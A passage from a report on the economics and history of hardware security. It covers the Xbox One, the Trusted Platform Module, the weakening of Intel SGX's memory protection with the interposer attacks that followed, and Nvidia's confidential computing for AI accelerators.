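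Hackers had modified every earlier console to run pirated games, according to Chen's *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019). The first Xbox, released in 2001, sent secret start-up code between two chips without encryption, so simple custom hardware could read it. In *SoK*, a 2024 review of attacks on circuit boards, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor attribute such failures to implementation errors and weak security design.

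For the Xbox One, Microsoft and AMD designed a custom chip that combined the main processors with a separate security processor. Chen began working on the console's security in 2011, according to Microsoft's *Tony Chen* profile page, early enough for that work to shape the chip. The designers treated everything outside the chip as untrustworthy, including the hard disk, flash storage and working memory.

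The console checks its software in stages as it starts, as the 4758 did. The first stage is a small permanent program in the security processor. The chip encrypts data before sending it to the working memory, so someone probing the connecting wires finds no readable keys or game code. All of this happens inside the main chip, so the console needs no sealed envelope and the chip can sit under an ordinary heat sink and fan.

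Microsoft said it aimed to make an attack cost more than the games it would unlock. Someone who would otherwise buy ten games at $60 each saves at most $600 by hacking a console, so an attack that costs $1,000 per console would lose them money. But this reasoning fails if one expert can find a flaw and publish a free program that exploits it on every console.

The designers therefore limited what a single flaw could reveal. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the summary of a conference talk, describes separate protection for games, the operating system, the software that isolates them from each other, and the firmware. Encryption keys also changed between software versions, so an attacker who broke one version could not automatically decrypt the next. Microsoft could repair flaws with an update, except those in the permanent start-up program, which no update could change.

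### How long it held

In 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed how to defeat that start-up program by briefly disturbing the chip's supply voltage. It was the first successful attack on this part of the console in roughly 12 years, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* (2026). TechSpot (2026) called it the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences, though someone may have managed it earlier in private.

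The attack gives access to the security processor and lets unapproved software run at every level, according to OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft's "Most Secure Product Ever"* (2026). Microsoft can't fix the flaw with an update. But the attack works only on the original model and is too complex for widespread use, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026). The design succeeded by Microsoft's standard, because pirates never had a cheap method during the console's main years on sale and Microsoft had replaced it in 2020.

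The record probably overstates the hardware's security a little. Microsoft let owners run their own programs in a developer mode, which removed one common reason for hacking the consoles. Many Xbox games were also available on PCs, where piracy was easier. Microsoft has not published how much the protection added to the price of the chip, and it sold no unprotected version for comparison.

### Which conditions an AI accelerator shares

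Cards and consoles became both cheap and secure under conditions that AI accelerators meet only in part.

| Condition | Bank card | Xbox One | AI accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| High volume | Billions a year | Tens of millions in total | Millions a year |
| Small secret or fixed software | Keys for one account | Only software approved by Microsoft | Large models and frequently changing programs |
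| Modest heat | Well under a watt | Roughly 100 watts | Up to 1,200 watts |
| Buyer bears the loss | Since 2015, whichever party lacks the chip | The maker itself | Often a different company |

Low volume is a weaker obstacle for accelerators than the table suggests. By the cost formula given earlier, a one-off expense of $50 million adds $50 to each of a million accelerators, less than 0.2% of a $30,000 price. The same expense adds about 1.7% to the price of a one-dollar card, even if a single manufacturer supplies the whole world.

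An accelerator could avoid the heat problem as the console does, by encrypting everything it sends out, so that it doesn't need a cover that traps heat. But it moves data to and from memory far faster than a console, and the encryption circuits would have to keep up. It would also need good voltage sensors like those in card chips, because encryption would not have stopped the 2026 attack, which came through the power supply.

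Software is harder to control. A cloud company that rents out accelerators can't approve a short list of programs in advance, because its customers write their own. A developer that uses accelerators only to run its own finished model could approve such a list, which would put it in much the same position as Microsoft.

The value of the secret is a bigger difference. A bank can cancel a stolen card, and a hacked console costs its maker a few game sales, but nobody can cancel a stolen copy of a model's weights. Spending a million dollars on an attack would make no sense for a bank card or a console, but it could be worthwhile for a leading AI model.

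Cloud companies often buy the accelerators, but the developers whose models run on them would bear the loss if those models were stolen. Similarly, before October 2015, American shops bought the card terminals while banks generally bore the losses from counterfeit cards. Visa and Mastercard could change who paid for the fraud because both groups depended on their networks. No private body has that role in AI, although Nvidia has some of the same leverage because so many cloud companies and developers depend on its chips.

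## The Trusted Platform Module: a cheap security chip that few buyers asked for

By 2011, more than 500 million PCs contained a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small chip that stores keys and records which software a PC has started. Wilson reported in *Technology now built into more than 500 million PCs* (2011) that most companies had not turned theirs on. The card networks had created demand for chips by changing who paid for fraud, but nobody had that power over PC owners. The module spread because PC makers could add it cheaply, the US military required it in the PCs it bought and, much later, Microsoft required it for running Windows.

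### What the module does

In its original form, the module is a separate chip on the PC's main circuit board. Like the 4758 with its banking software, it keeps one main key inside and stores the others, encrypted, on the host computer. A thief who copies the PC's disk can't use those keys without that particular chip.

The module also keeps a record of the start-up process, which Osborn and Challener describe in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (2013). (Challener worked on the first TPM chip at IBM.) Before each program hands over to the next, it computes a hash of that next program and sends it to the module. The module keeps the record in registers that no program can set directly. Software can only extend them by a fixed rule:

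new value = hash(old value followed by the hash of the next program)

If malware replaces the program that loads the operating system, its hash enters the register before it runs, and every later value depends on that hash. To hide, the malware would have to find an input that brings the register back to the expected value, which is infeasible with a sound hash function. But the record is only as trustworthy as its first entry, so the PC's maker has to write-protect the code that runs first.

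Software can use this record to seal a key, which means the module releases the key only if the registers hold the right values. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, seals its key this way, so the disk stays locked if someone has altered the start-up programs. The module can also sign the register values for a remote server, which is called attestation. A company can use attestation to keep altered laptops off its network.

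The module can't stop a program from running, so a PC full of malware will still start. *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024), guidance from the US National Security Agency, calls the module "an observer by design". Other software has to check the module's record and act on it.

### A few dollars for the chip, far more to use it

The designers made the module passive to save money. They thought PC makers would adopt it widely only if it added $1 or less to the cost of a PC, according to Osborn and Challener.

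Early modules cost more than that. In February 2004, separate chips typically sold for less than $10 in volume, according to LinuxSecurity. Later that year, National Semiconductor offered chips with a built-in module for $5 for desktops and $7 for notebooks in batches of 1,000, according to *PC Chip Will Protect Users From Hackers and Viruses* (2004). Those chips also handled basic input and output, which every PC needed anyway, so the module accounted for only part of the price. A Lenovo manager told eWeek in 2005 that including a module cost "almost nothing".

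Using the module cost much more than buying it. Steven Sprague, whose company Wave Systems sold software for it, told Wilson that a PC equipped for trusted computing might cost around $300 more than an ordinary one. He gave no breakdown, but the chip can explain only a few dollars of that. He also said that many IT staff didn't understand the technology and that most vendors gave them too little guidance. The cost formula given earlier leaves out the work of setting up a security feature and training people to use it, which for the TPM probably cost more than everything else.

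### The protest that left it switched off

IBM first put security chips in business PCs in 1999. According to Anderson's *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), Intel had planned to build similar functions into its main processors by 2000. Intel paused after the public reacted badly to the serial number in its Pentium III processor. It then set up a consortium with Microsoft and others, which later became the Trusted Computing Group.

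Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge and one of the project's best-known critics, argued that it would transfer control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote the software. A film company could demand an attestation before sending a film and refuse any PC whose player allowed copying. A software company could encrypt its customers' documents so that no competing program could open them.

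The consortium's marketing chair, Brian Berger, told eWeek that the group had never been interested in copy protection and that a module alone couldn't provide it. But the consortium could not promise how others would use a signed record. A film company can use one to reject an unapproved player, just as an employer can use one to reject an infected laptop.

In response to the protests, the consortium recommended that manufacturers ship the module switched off. Owners had to turn it on in the PC's firmware settings, which few ever opened. Osborn and Challener call this the biggest obstacle to the module's adoption. The next version, TPM 2.0, was on by default.

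### Adoption by rule

Shipments of PCs with a Trusted Platform Module rose from 8 million in 2004 to an estimated 20 million in 2005, largely because Dell began to include them, according to TechNewsWorld's *Computers with Security Chips Poised for Takeoff*. The US Army was an early large customer. It bought its first laptops with modules in March 2006 and then decided to require one in every new PC, although it had not finished the software to use them, according to Nextgov's *Army requires security hardware for all PCs* (2006).

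The whole Department of Defense followed a year later. Its memorandum of 3 July, *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (2007), required a module in all new computers where one was available. Anyone who bought a computer without one had to justify the choice in writing.

The rule increased sales of the modules but did not necessarily get buyers to use them. In 2024, the NSA was still explaining that the department's instruction requires defence organisations only to buy the modules, though separate configuration rules require many networked machines to protect login credentials with them. The proposed legal duties for AI chips could have the same result if they specify what a chip must contain but not what its owner must do with it.

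Civilian companies were no keener. At a 2011 trusted computing conference sponsored mainly by the NSA, a speaker asked everyone who thought the technology was ready to deploy to stand up, and nobody did. Sprague could point to large projects at PricewaterhouseCoopers and the chemical company BASF, but together they covered only about 165,000 machines.

Microsoft had more leverage than the Pentagon, and in June 2021 it announced that Windows 11 would require TPM 2.0. Until then, PC makers had chosen whether to include a module and owners had chosen whether to enable it, as ITPro's *What is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM)* explains. Microsoft said that PCs needed the module to protect against ransomware and attacks by nation-states. secret.club (2021), a blog by security researchers, revived the old objection, calling the requirement a step towards protecting the PC against its owner.

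Within days, add-on modules had quadrupled in price and sold out, according to CNX Software's *TPM 2.0 modules quadruple in price, run out of stock*. The modules' security had not improved, so the new buyers presumably wanted to run Windows 11 or to resell the modules at a profit to people who did.

Much of the cost fell on owners of older PCs, who had to buy a new computer if theirs could not meet the requirement and they wanted a supported version of Windows 11. ITPro notes that Windows 11 could run without a module, but only in an unsupported form that might not receive updates. Microsoft kept the requirement, and in the 2024 post *TPM 2.0*, Hosking called the module a "non-negotiable standard" for Windows. Windows Central's *Microsoft makes its stringent TPM 2.0 Windows 11 upgrade requirement "non-negotiable"* warned that the policy could lead to a record number of discarded and unsupported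 PCs.

### Keys on exposed wires

A separate module has a weakness that shielding on the chip cannot fix. When a PC starts normally, the module sends the disk key to the processor over wires on the circuit board, and in many designs the key is unencrypted. Anderson identified these wires as a weak spot in 2003, and the first Xbox had a similar flaw. Security researchers have since used cheap equipment to read BitLocker keys from the wires of ordinary laptops. The NSA recommends that BitLocker users also set a PIN until encrypted connections become widely available.

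Moving the module inside the main processor removes the wires between them. *fTPM* (Raj, Saroiu and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft version that runs as firmware in a TEE on phone and tablet processors. Millions of devices used it, and it was much faster than separate chips. It still needed some special hardware because the processors had no secure storage of their own. Microsoft required device makers to provide flash memory that resists attempts to restore old data, and a unique secret in the chip's fuses.

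Intel and AMD now also build TPMs into PC processors. Intel's *What Is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM)?* (2025) describes the TPM as a security chip on the computer's CPU.

Moving the module into the main processor also gave up some physical protection. Raj and colleagues don't consider attackers who inspect the inside of the processor, read the device's working memory or measure its power use. *Infineon Announces Trusted Platform Module to Enhance PC Security* (2005), by contrast, describes a separate module that came from a family of chips for high-security cards and had an active shield across its surface. The NSA finds that separate modules often have stronger tamper protection, while built-in ones are far less exposed to eavesdropping, and it doesn't say which is better overall. For an ordinary laptop the built-in module is probably better, because a thief is more likely to have cheap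 probes than access to a chip laboratory.

### Do the losses fall on someone else?

The module's history is a useful test of several explanations that economists and security engineers give for weak security. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson argued that security fails when the people who could prevent a loss don't bear it. His main example is cash-machine fraud. When a customer disputed a withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

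An economist would call the customer's loss an externality, a harm that a decision imposes on someone who had no part in it. For example, when an agency loses a laptop, the people whose records were on it bear part of the harm, but they had no say in how the agency protected it. SC Media mentions data losses at the Veterans Administration and Boeing as a reason for agencies to encrypt their machines. As the theory predicts, the Pentagon, which would bear much of the damage from losing its own data, was an early buyer of modules.

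Attestation mostly helps the networks and companies that receive the signed record, but the PC's owner pays for the chip and sets it up.

Yet many companies had their own secrets on their laptops and would have suffered directly if a thief had read them. They still left the module turned off, even though they had already paid for it. Externalities help explain who pushed for the module, but not why so many owners ignored it.

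### Can buyers tell good security from bad?

George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars offers a different reason for weak security. In Anderson's version, a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer the average, $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car for that, so only lemons remain and the price falls to $1,000. If buyers of security products can't judge quality either, they won't pay extra for a better product, and companies have no reason to make one.

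A shielded chip and a firmware module can both satisfy the Windows 11 TPM requirement, though they resist different attacks. A buyer who sees only "TPM 2.0" on a feature list can't tell which one the computer has, so they have no reason to pay for the shielding.

Certificates are meant to solve this problem by giving buyers information they can't get for themselves. Infineon expected its 2005 module to pass a Common Criteria evaluation at EAL4+. Anderson doubted that such certificates were reliable, because the manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory and so has an incentive to pick a lenient one. ABI Research's *Product, Pricing & Manufacturing Analysis of Hardware-Based Trusted Platform Modules* (2026) finds that certified modules command a premium even though prices in general are falling, so some buyers evidently trust the certificates more than Anderson did.

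Akerlof's argument is about what people will pay, so it does little to explain why hundreds of millions of modules sat unused after people had bought them. It better explains why most PCs have a basic module instead of an excellent one.

### Did manufacturers put speed before security?

Anderson also argued that companies in markets such as PC software have good reason to release a product quickly and secure it later. Customers prefer the system most other people use, so an early lead can become permanent. A company has to attract software developers to win that lead, and strict security makes the developers' work harder.

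PC makers added the module to a design that was already nearly two decades old, and the Army bought hardware before its software was ready. Both facts fit this argument. Early specifications also had faults. Raj and colleagues note that version 1.1 was vulnerable to an unsophisticated attack. Version 1.2 was so ambiguous that different manufacturers' chips behaved differently, and some could not be updated.

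The most important decisions, however, had causes other than haste. The consortium left the module switched off because of the protests, and the designers kept it passive to save money. One awkward feature of version 1.2 came from American export law, which required manufacturers of chips with symmetric encryption, where the same key encrypts and decrypts, to keep burdensome records. The designers therefore relied on RSA alone, a slower method that handles only very small messages, and had to take shortcuts to make it work.

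The timing of the Windows 11 requirement is only weak evidence for the argument. Microsoft required the module after it had won the market, but by then it had dominated PC operating systems for decades. It may also have been waiting until enough PCs had the module.

### Perhaps buyers were right

A simpler possibility is that most PC owners didn't need the module. Attackers could usually reach a PC over the internet, so they had little reason to open one, and someone who stole a laptop probably wanted to sell it.

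If a hypothetical laptop has a 1% chance of being stolen each year and lasts four years, the total risk is about 4%. Paying $300 for protection then makes sense only if it would save at least $7,500 when a theft happens. The chip alone, at $1, would have to save only $25. Under these assumptions, it could be reasonable for a PC maker to include the module and for the owner not to set it up.

Buyers also had substitutes for the TPM. In its 2007 memorandum, the Pentagon required mobile devices to be encrypted immediately with products already on the market, and asked for TPMs in anticipation of future products. The encryption agreements announced that June could have been worth more than $79 million. This kind of software protected the data on a stolen laptop without a TPM, so adding a TPM was worth less than the full value of the data.

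The rarity of physical attacks can't fully explain why few buyers asked for the module, because the consortium designed it largely in response to malware, which was common. But the module's benefit against malware was also limited. Anderson pointed out in 2003 that viruses often exploit features of legitimate programs such as Microsoft Office. A PC with such a virus could start with the right software, and its module would record nothing wrong.

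## Intel SGX and its successors: physical protection traded for speed and memory

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced in PC processors in 2015, originally protected a program's data even from someone who could read and rewrite the computer's memory. When Intel brought SGX to large servers in 2021, it left out most of the physical protection so that the processors could cover far more memory and run faster. Researchers have since broken the server versions with home-made devices that cost less than $1,000. This matters for AI because cloud companies combine these processors with Nvidia accelerators to run AI models confidentially.

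### How the first SGX protected memory

SGX lets a program run part of its code in an enclave, a TEE inside an ordinary application. The processor stops the operating system and all other software from reading the enclave. But the processor can hold only a little data, so it keeps the rest in separate memory modules. That data travels over wires on the circuit board, where someone with the right equipment can read or change it.

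*A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes the circuit that Intel placed between the processor and its memory to prevent this. Gueron treats everything outside the processor's package as untrusted. The engine encrypts memory in blocks of 64 bytes, using a secret key, the block's address and a counter that rises each time the processor writes to that block. If a program writes the same data to the same place twice, the two encrypted versions look unrelated.

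For each block, the engine also computes a 56-bit authentication tag, a checksum that nobody can produce without a second secret key. If someone alters the encrypted data, the tag no longer matches.

A tag alone can't detect a replay attack. An attacker copies a block with its tag and counter, waits until the program changes the block, and then restores the old copies. The old tag still matches the old block and counter, so the check passes. An attacker could repeatedly reset a program's count of wrong PIN attempts to zero this way. Gueron considers a worse case, in which the attacker replaces an approved enclave's code with recorded code from a malicious one, while the processor continues to attest to the approved enclave.

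Keeping every counter on the chip would prevent replays, but storage there is scarce and expensive, so the engine arranges the counters in a tree. Eight counters share a block, and the engine computes that block's tag with a counter one level higher. Eight of those higher counters also share a block, so each level is an eighth of the size of the one below. The top level takes up only 4 kilobytes and stays on the chip. Each write increments the counters on the path to the top. To replay an old block, an attacker would also have to replay every counter above it, including the one at the top level, which the attacker can't alter because it is on the chip.

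After a failed check, the engine locks the memory and the computer must restart with new keys. An attacker who guesses a tag has a 1 in 2^56 chance of being right. Gueron calculates that a successful guess would take about two million years on average, even at one restart per millisecond.

### One read, six trips to memory

An ordinary processor makes one trip to memory to read one block. In Gueron's design, a fully checked read takes six trips, which fetch:

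1. the encrypted data
2. the block that contains the data's authentication tag
3. the block that contains the data's counter
4. a block from the lowest level of the tree, to check the data's counter
5. a block from the second level, to check the first
6. a block from the third level, to check the second

The engine then checks the third level against the top level on the chip. To save trips, it keeps recently used counters in a small cache on the processor. It has already checked those counters, so it can stop as soon as it reaches one. If the data's own counter is in the cache, the read takes only two trips, for the data and its tag. Writing takes more trips than reading because the engine must also update the counters.

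The tags and counters take up space too. By default, SGX set aside 128 megabytes of memory, of which programs could use 96.

Gueron measured the slowdown with a program that plays the board game Go, run on ten different inputs. The program ran between 2.2% and 14% slower with the engine active, and 5.5% slower on average. The slowdown tended to be greater on inputs that made the program use memory more heavily. To isolate the engine's effect, Gueron chose a test in which the whole enclave fitted into protected memory. A larger program had to keep moving encrypted data in and out of the protected region, which slowed it further.

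### What Intel left out of the server version

By the time Intel adapted SGX for large servers, programmers had started putting whole applications into enclaves, and 96 megabytes of protected memory was far too little. Intel's engineers considered enlarging the tree (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021, *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*). Each extra level would multiply the protected memory by eight but add a memory access when the counters were not in the cache.

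By that rule, enlarging the region from 128 megabytes to 512 gigabytes would take four more levels, so a fully checked read would need ten trips. If the layout kept its proportions, about 128 of the 512 gigabytes would be unavailable for data. The server's owner would still have to buy that memory, and the customer's programs would run more slowly.

Johnson and colleagues call the choice a "performance vs security trade-off". Intel removed the tree, the tags and the counters, and replaced the old encryption with AES-XTS, a standard method. Encryption then added only a small delay to each memory access. Protected memory grew from at most 256 megabytes to 512 gigabytes per processor, or a terabyte on a two-processor server, according to Intel's support page on the change.

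The engineers kept the protection against hostile software. They used a spare bit in the memory's error-correction data to mark blocks that belong to an enclave, and had the firmware check at start-up that no two protected addresses lead to the same location in memory. They also kept counters and replay protection on the link between two processors, because the link's wires are exposed too. Protecting the link presumably adds much less overhead than protecting memory, because the processors only have to keep track of messages and don't need a counter for every block of memory.

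Intel later added an optional integrity mode, which brings back a 28-bit tag. The processor stores the tag in the space for error correction, so it needs no extra memory accesses. This weakens the correction of ordinary memory errors, as Intel (2026) explains in a technical paper on its memory protections. The mode still can't detect a replay, because an old block matches its old tag.

The table combines Intel's own ratings from 2021 and 2026. TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) is Intel's newer technology. It protects a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that a cloud customer rents.

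| Protection against physical attacks on memory | First SGX | Server SGX and TDX, default mode | Server SGX and TDX, integrity mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps data secret | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Detects altered data | Yes | No | Partly |
| Detects replayed data | Yes | No | No |

This is probably the clearest recorded case of a chipmaker weakening physical protection to save performance. Intel was open about the loss. *Document SGX micro architecture and kernel internals* (Dr. Greg, 2020), a message to the Linux developers' mailing list, quotes draft documentation that already described it. According to the draft, an attacker would need an interposer, a small circuit placed between a memory module and its socket, to exploit it.

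On a hypothetical $10,000 server, the old protection would have cost about $580 at a 5.5% slowdown and about $1,630 at 14%, not counting the extra memory. A deeper tree and memory-intensive server programs would probably have made the slowdown larger than in Gueron's test.

Nobody knows how many of Intel's server customers would have paid for stronger physical protection, because Intel didn't offer them a choice of two grades, as IBM did with its 4758 card. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), Intel has also discontinued SGX on PCs, partly for performance reasons.

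### Why equal data became equal ciphertext

AES-XTS encrypts data with a key and an address but no counter, so writing the same data to the same address produces the same ciphertext as long as the key stays the same. Intel couldn't simply keep the counters and drop the tree, because the processor would still have to store and fetch a counter for each block, and an attacker could return an unprotected counter to an earlier value.

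Someone who can watch the wires can therefore learn which ciphertext stands for which value. If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, the attacker sees two ciphertexts alternate there and needs to learn the answer only once to recognise it every time after that. Many cryptographic programs are vulnerable in a similar way because they process a secret key in small pieces, each with only a few possible values.

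Intel divides each 64-byte block into four parts for encryption, so an attacker can compile a separate dictionary for each 16-byte part. The 2026 paper suggests that programmers mix fresh random data into their secrets at every write. This takes extra storage, and each program's author has to implement it. Adding random data only once makes the dictionary larger but doesn't stop an attacker from compiling it.

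AMD made much the same choice. Its SEV-SNP technology protects whole virtual machines from the hypervisor, the cloud company's software that runs them. Sakurai notes that, like Intel's server processors, it encrypts memory without counters. The processor blocks a hostile hypervisor by checking a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. AMD's newest server processors also stop the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext, so software can no longer compile a dictionary, but anyone who taps the memory wires still can.

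### Cheap devices on the memory wires

For years, such attacks seemed to require a well-funded laboratory. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone watching the memory wires could learn which addresses an enclave used, because SGX did not encrypt the addresses. Later researchers cited an equipment cost of about $170,000.

De Meulemeester's *BadRAM* describes a later and cheaper attack, which needed about $10 of equipment and one-time access to a memory module. It made two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which broke SEV-SNP's attestation. Intel's processors already checked for this at start-up, and AMD added a similar check.

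A check at start-up can't catch a device that starts redirecting addresses later. In September 2025, KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, an attack that uses an interposer costing less than €50 to redirect memory accesses on Intel and AMD servers. It let the researchers read and write memory that SGX was supposed to protect. Security advisories published that month included no fix, and the researchers told SecurityWeek that software and firmware updates could not fix the weakness.

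WireTap, which a different team published soon afterwards, only observes memory traffic. The researchers compiled a dictionary of ciphertexts and used it to extract the attestation key from an SGX server that Intel's checks rated as fully trusted. SecurityWeek reported that with the key, they could make a member of the storage network Crust appear to store files it didn't have.

Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The WireTap researchers and their colleagues then attacked servers with DDR5, the current type. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that their equipment, built from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, worked against SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP.

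| Attack | Announced | Cost of equipment | Memory | Systems affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under €50 | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | October 2025 | – | DDR4 | SGX |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |

These figures exclude the researchers' time and skill, which would have cost far more than the parts. But repeating an attack is much cheaper than developing it, and the Battering RAM team published everything needed to build its device. In Ansari's three tiers of attackers, the lowest tier that can carry out physical attacks is well-resourced groups, but a capable hobbyist could afford the parts for any of these attacks.

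An attacker also gains more from breaking SGX or TDX than from breaking a bank card. Both rely on one Intel-approved enclave in each server to certify the keys that sign attestations. Chuang and colleagues extracted that enclave's key from a fully updated server and could then sign a valid report about any software on any computer, including one without a TEE. An attacker with one stolen attestation key can deceive every customer who accepts it until Intel learns of the theft and revokes the key.

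Chuang and colleagues tested their attack on BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and processes millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator could have read BuilderNet's secrets and traded ahead of its users without detection. They also showed that an operator could obtain the master key of Secret Network, a blockchain with a market value of $57 million that uses SGX to keep its contracts confidential.

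### Borrowed proofs from Nvidia GPUs

A stolen processor key also undermines attestations from AI accelerators. An Nvidia GPU signs its own report showing that it is genuine and running in confidential mode, but the customer also needs to know that this GPU is attached to the computer doing the work. Software in the main processor's TEE normally confirms this, and the customer trusts that software because the processor has attested to it.

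Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report and presented it alongside a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. The customer's checks passed, although the work ran without any TEE protection. They demonstrated this on a service hosting programming notebooks and an interface to a language model, both built with dstack, a toolkit for confidential computing.

The researchers did not have to break into the GPU or steal its key. An AI developer who released model weights after the same checks could be sending them to an unprotected machine. Better protection inside the GPU would not prevent this unless the GPU could also prove where it was connected.

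### A dispute about who the attacker is

Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised their products would withstand such attacks. Intel (2025) said it would not list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and pointed to the limits it had published in 2021. It repeated that position for DDR5 servers in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no countermeasures, because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model.

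The vendors' documents support them on this point. The 2021 paper by Johnson and colleagues says that the server version of SGX does not protect memory from physical tampering or replay, and Intel's white paper on TDX says that TDX does not protect against physical replay either.

Chuang and colleagues answer that customers use the products as if those limits did not exist. The vendors assume a guarded data centre, but many blockchain services let anyone join from anywhere if their machine has a valid attestation. The operator may keep the machine at home and profit from attacking it.

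The problem is less obvious in a commercial cloud, where the building has guards and the operator has a reputation to lose. A customer who mainly fears hackers, or other customers on the same server, gives up little by relying on those guards. But cloud companies also sell confidential computing to customers who don't want to trust the company that owns the building and employs the guards. Johnson and colleagues write that server owners would like to tell customers "you don't have to trust us to not reveal your data". In the same paper, they explain why Intel removed the protection against anyone who can reach the memory.

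The vendors are right that they disclosed the limits, but a buyer can easily miss them. Intel's support page, last reviewed in June 2026, calls its server enclaves' memory "integrity-protected" without mentioning that this applies only to software attacks. Intel's annual report on platform security (Intel, 2026) advertises "end-to-end protection" for sensitive AI workloads. As with the TPM, buyers can't tell from a feature list which attackers a product resists.

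Removing the integrity tree helped many of Intel's customers as well as Intel. With the tree, customers would have had slower programs and probably higher rents, and many had no data that anyone would break into a data centre to steal. Because those customers didn't need the tree, Intel also removed it for the ones who did.

### New attacks and partial fixes in 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented an interposer, built from $159 of parts, that makes DDR5 memory discard selected writes. The processor then reads old data as if it were new. The attacker must already control the server's software and needs one short visit to install the device. Insiders could do this, as could someone who handles the server during delivery or a government that compels access.

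Earlier DDR5 interposers could only observe memory traffic, and they had to slow the memory down to do so. DDRop works with the memory at full speed. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that it is also the first interposer attack to alter protected data on an up-to-date TDX system. In TDX's default mode, the researchers read another customer's protected memory without leaving any sign in that customer's attestation.

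The optional integrity mode would stop an attacker from tampering with other customers' virtual machines in this way. But the attacker could still run their own malicious virtual machine and change the record of its initial software so that it passed attestation as a trusted one. The counter tree in the first SGX was designed to catch this kind of stale data.

Researchers also kept finding attacks that need no physical access, and the vendors' threat models do include these. *Mior* (2026) describes a software attack on SEV-SNP that diverts the security processor's data to a device the attacker controls while the server starts up. The start-up checks pass, but important memory protections never become active. *SKYFALL* uses traces left in the processor's cache to read data from protected virtual machines, and AMD listed that flaw in the vulnerability catalogue. A customer who trusts a data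 centre's physical security therefore still depends on prompt software and firmware updates.

The main response to physical attacks has been to prove who owns a server. An ordinary attestation identifies the processor and its software but not the building they are in. Sakurai's TEE Anchor adds a certificate in which an organisation lists the unique identity numbers of its processors. A customer accepts an attestation only if such a certificate lists the processor's number, so a key stolen from a server that a cloud company doesn't own can't be used to impersonate that company. The check adds about five milliseconds. Intel offers a similar scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsements, and AMD gives registered cloud companies a special signing key.

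Knowing the owner would also help with a problem that SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported in July. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could redirect a customer's connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the redirection. The flaw affected the system WhatsApp uses to process private messages with AI.

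Ownership certificates cost almost nothing because they add no physical protection. Sakurai assumes that no attacker can reach the organisation's own machines, but a dishonest technician can, and so can a cloud company under a government order. Customers who adopted confidential computing to avoid trusting the cloud company therefore have to trust it again.

A hardware fix does not appear to be close. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors with an update, and Sakurai considers waiting for new hardware unrealistic. Amir (2026) reported in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is adding tamper resistance to the back of some of its silicon. However, the article shows a Versal Gen 2, a reprogrammable chip, rather than a server processor that runs SEV-SNP. A shield on the chip would also not stop an interposer,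 which works on the wires outside the chip.

In slides on BadRAM, De Meulemeester lists two remedies that are more fundamental. One is stronger cryptography, which De Meulemeester describes as "abandoned by Intel, AMD, and Arm". The other is to build the memory into the same package as the processor, which limits how much memory a server can have and prevents adding more later. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already have their main memory inside the package, so they have no memory socket where someone could insert an interposer.

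## Nvidia's confidential computing: what AI accelerators now protect and what they leave out

Nvidia's accelerators encrypt most data that leaves the chip's package but leave data inside it unencrypted, so confidential computing barely slows the calculations themselves. The slowdown occurs at the connections out of the package, and a job can lose from 1% to about half of its speed, depending mostly on how its software uses them. Nvidia does not promise protection against a skilled attacker who opens the package.

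### From signed firmware to a protected rack

Nvidia added its protections gradually. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) traces them from the V100, an older accelerator that authenticated its firmware. Nvidia later encrypted the firmware to make it harder for attackers to study, then added a separate microcontroller to check that the firmware was still valid. The H100, from the Hopper generation, was the first Nvidia accelerator to offer full confidential computing.

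Nvidia based its confidential computing partly on copy protection for films. Its GPUs already had circuits that stop most of the chip from copying decoded films out of a reserved area of memory. Nvidia's engineers adapted these circuits for a trial on the generation before Hopper, which could keep data confidential but not protect code. They requested the missing features for the H100 late in its development. Building on existing circuits presumably kept the one-off cost down.

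Each H100 stores a private identity key in its fuses, and Nvidia destroys all other copies during manufacture. After every full reset, the chip generates a new key to sign attestations and certifies it with the identity key.

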